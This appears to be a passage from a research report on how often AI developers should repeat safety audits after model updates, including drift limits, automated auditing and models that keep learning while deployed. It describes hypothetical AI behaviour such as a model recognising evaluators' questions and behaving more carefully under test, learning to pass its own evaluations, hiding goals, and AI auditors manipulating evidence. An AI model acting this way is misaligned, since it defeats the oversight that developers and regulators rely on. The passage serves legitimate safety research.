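The simplest rule would be to repeat every check after every update. Its supporters can argue that any narrower rule requires the developer to know which findings the update left unchanged, which nobody knows until they have checked. The evidence in earlier sections partly supports this argument, since a developer who had used the length of a fine-tuning run or the change in perplexity to decide what to recheck would have skipped checks that were needed.

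Selective checking also allows drift. Suppose the developer compares each checkpoint with the one before and tolerates a shift of up to 0.25 standard deviations in its probe's scores. Ten updates that each raise the scores by 0.1 standard deviations would all pass, but together they would raise the scores by one standard deviation and the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 9%. The developer can prevent this without re-running everything by comparing each checkpoint with the last one it audited in full. The third update would then exceed the limit.

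A fixed rule also limits conflicts of interest. The people who decide whether a finding carries over usually work for the company that wants to release the model. The rule takes that decision away from them, and outsiders can easily see whether the company followed it.

The objection to frequent full audits is that they take too much time and compute. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case and Anthropic's pilot sabotage report each took months of work, which is too slow for a model that changes every month. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which covers watching models at work but not repeated audits. Quality can also suffer when audits are frequent, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. A company that must repeat a full audit every month may do it poorly, and staff who have seen 11 clean audits may not read the twelfth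 with care.

### How far automation weakens the cost objection

A heading in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* states that more frequent deployments require evaluations that scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

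Automated systems now do some safety work that people used to do. Anthropic aimed to find ways past its own chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers, and declared the goal met in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. OpenAI similarly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain its training runs.

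Success is easy to recognise in these tasks, because the classifier either let the dangerous request through or blocked it. An audit for concealed goals mostly produces reports that nothing was found, and someone has to judge how much to trust those reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full audit takes 400 hours, with 300 spent running tests and 100 judging the results. If automation removes 95% of the running time, the audit takes 115 hours. That is about three and a half times faster, but speeding up the tests further can't bring the total below 100 hours.

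A developer could also have an AI system do the judging, and Anthropic's August report includes a section with Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That adds another interpreter, and someone must measure its error rate. It may also share blind spots with the model under review, especially if the same company trained both with the same methods. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, because those systems might manipulate the evidence.

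Automated auditors also improve quickly, and each improvement changes the interpreter. The developer should therefore keep a frozen copy of the old auditor for comparison and use the new one to look for problems.

Automation therefore answers the cost objection for the part of an audit that runs without people. After every change to the weights, a developer can repeat the automated checks: alarm rates, AUC on stored prompts, interventions on important features, and an agent's search for planted goals. Its staff can then work only on the results that changed, and do a full audit when the update was large or the developer has reached its limit on narrower checks. The objection still mostly holds for the part that needs expert judgement, and the claim about concealed goals depends on that part.

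### Models that learn while in use

All these rules assume that the developer knows when it has a new checkpoint, but a model that keeps learning from its users has no such moment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Today its makers would train it, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, and the evaluation would describe the product until the next version. If CodeBot instead adjusted its weights whenever a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, the model in month six would no longer be the one the evaluators tested.

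Memory and document retrieval change a model's inputs, as a new system prompt does, but leave its weights unchanged. If someone stores harmful text in the memory, the developer can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

CodeBot could drift unintentionally. It might learn how to exploit security flaws from legitimate conversations with security researchers. It might also learn that users who object to a refusal are usually honest professionals, and so refuse less and less often. Or it could learn to recognise an evaluator's formal, systematic questions and behave more carefully when it sees them. In that last case, repeating the behavioural tests would give falsely reassuring results.

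The Oxford post proposes several remedies, none of them fully developed. A regulator could require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic new evaluation if it moves beyond that distance. Developers could log what the model learned and when, and separate the parts of the network that carry safety behaviour from the parts that learn.

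A limit on drift should cap how far the quantities in the safety case, such as the probe's alarm rate, have moved since the last audited checkpoint. The distance between the weights and the overall similarity of the internals are more obvious measures, but earlier sections showed that they can mislead.

Frequent testing also produces many false warnings. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check raised a warning for about 10% of undamaged cases. If the model updated every hour and the developer ran this check each time, about 720 checks a month would produce more than 70 false warnings. Checking one saved copy a day would reduce that to about three, but a damaging update could then serve users for up to a day before anyone noticed. The developer would also have to keep the last good copy to go back to.

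Another problem raised in the post is that a model that learns from everything might learn from its own evaluations and get better at passing them. Staff can reduce this risk by testing a saved copy that has stopped learning and keeping the transcripts out of the training data. This does not help if the model has already learned from ordinary use what a test looks like.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks interpretability could help here. If researchers had identified, say, 50 features that implement refusal, a program could check them after every batch of learning, with far less work than testing thousands of prompts. This might detect a weakening refusal mechanism before the model failed to refuse a prompt. The Initiative acknowledges that such tools do not yet exist and that current methods assume the model does not change.

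The experiments on ordinary updates suggest that a new check should test whether the features still change the answer, as well as whether they are active. The refusal signal survived in the checkpoint that Guo and colleagues broke, so a check of activity alone could have passed it. Checking 50 known features can also show that an old safeguard is weakening, but it cannot reveal a goal that the model has learned elsewhere in the network.

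According to the post, frontier models do not yet learn this way at scale and may not for some time. Until they do, a developer that wants an assistant to adapt to its engineers can store what the assistant learns in notes and keep the weights frozen. The assistant will adapt less deeply, but each finding will still refer to a checkpoint that the developer can load and retest.
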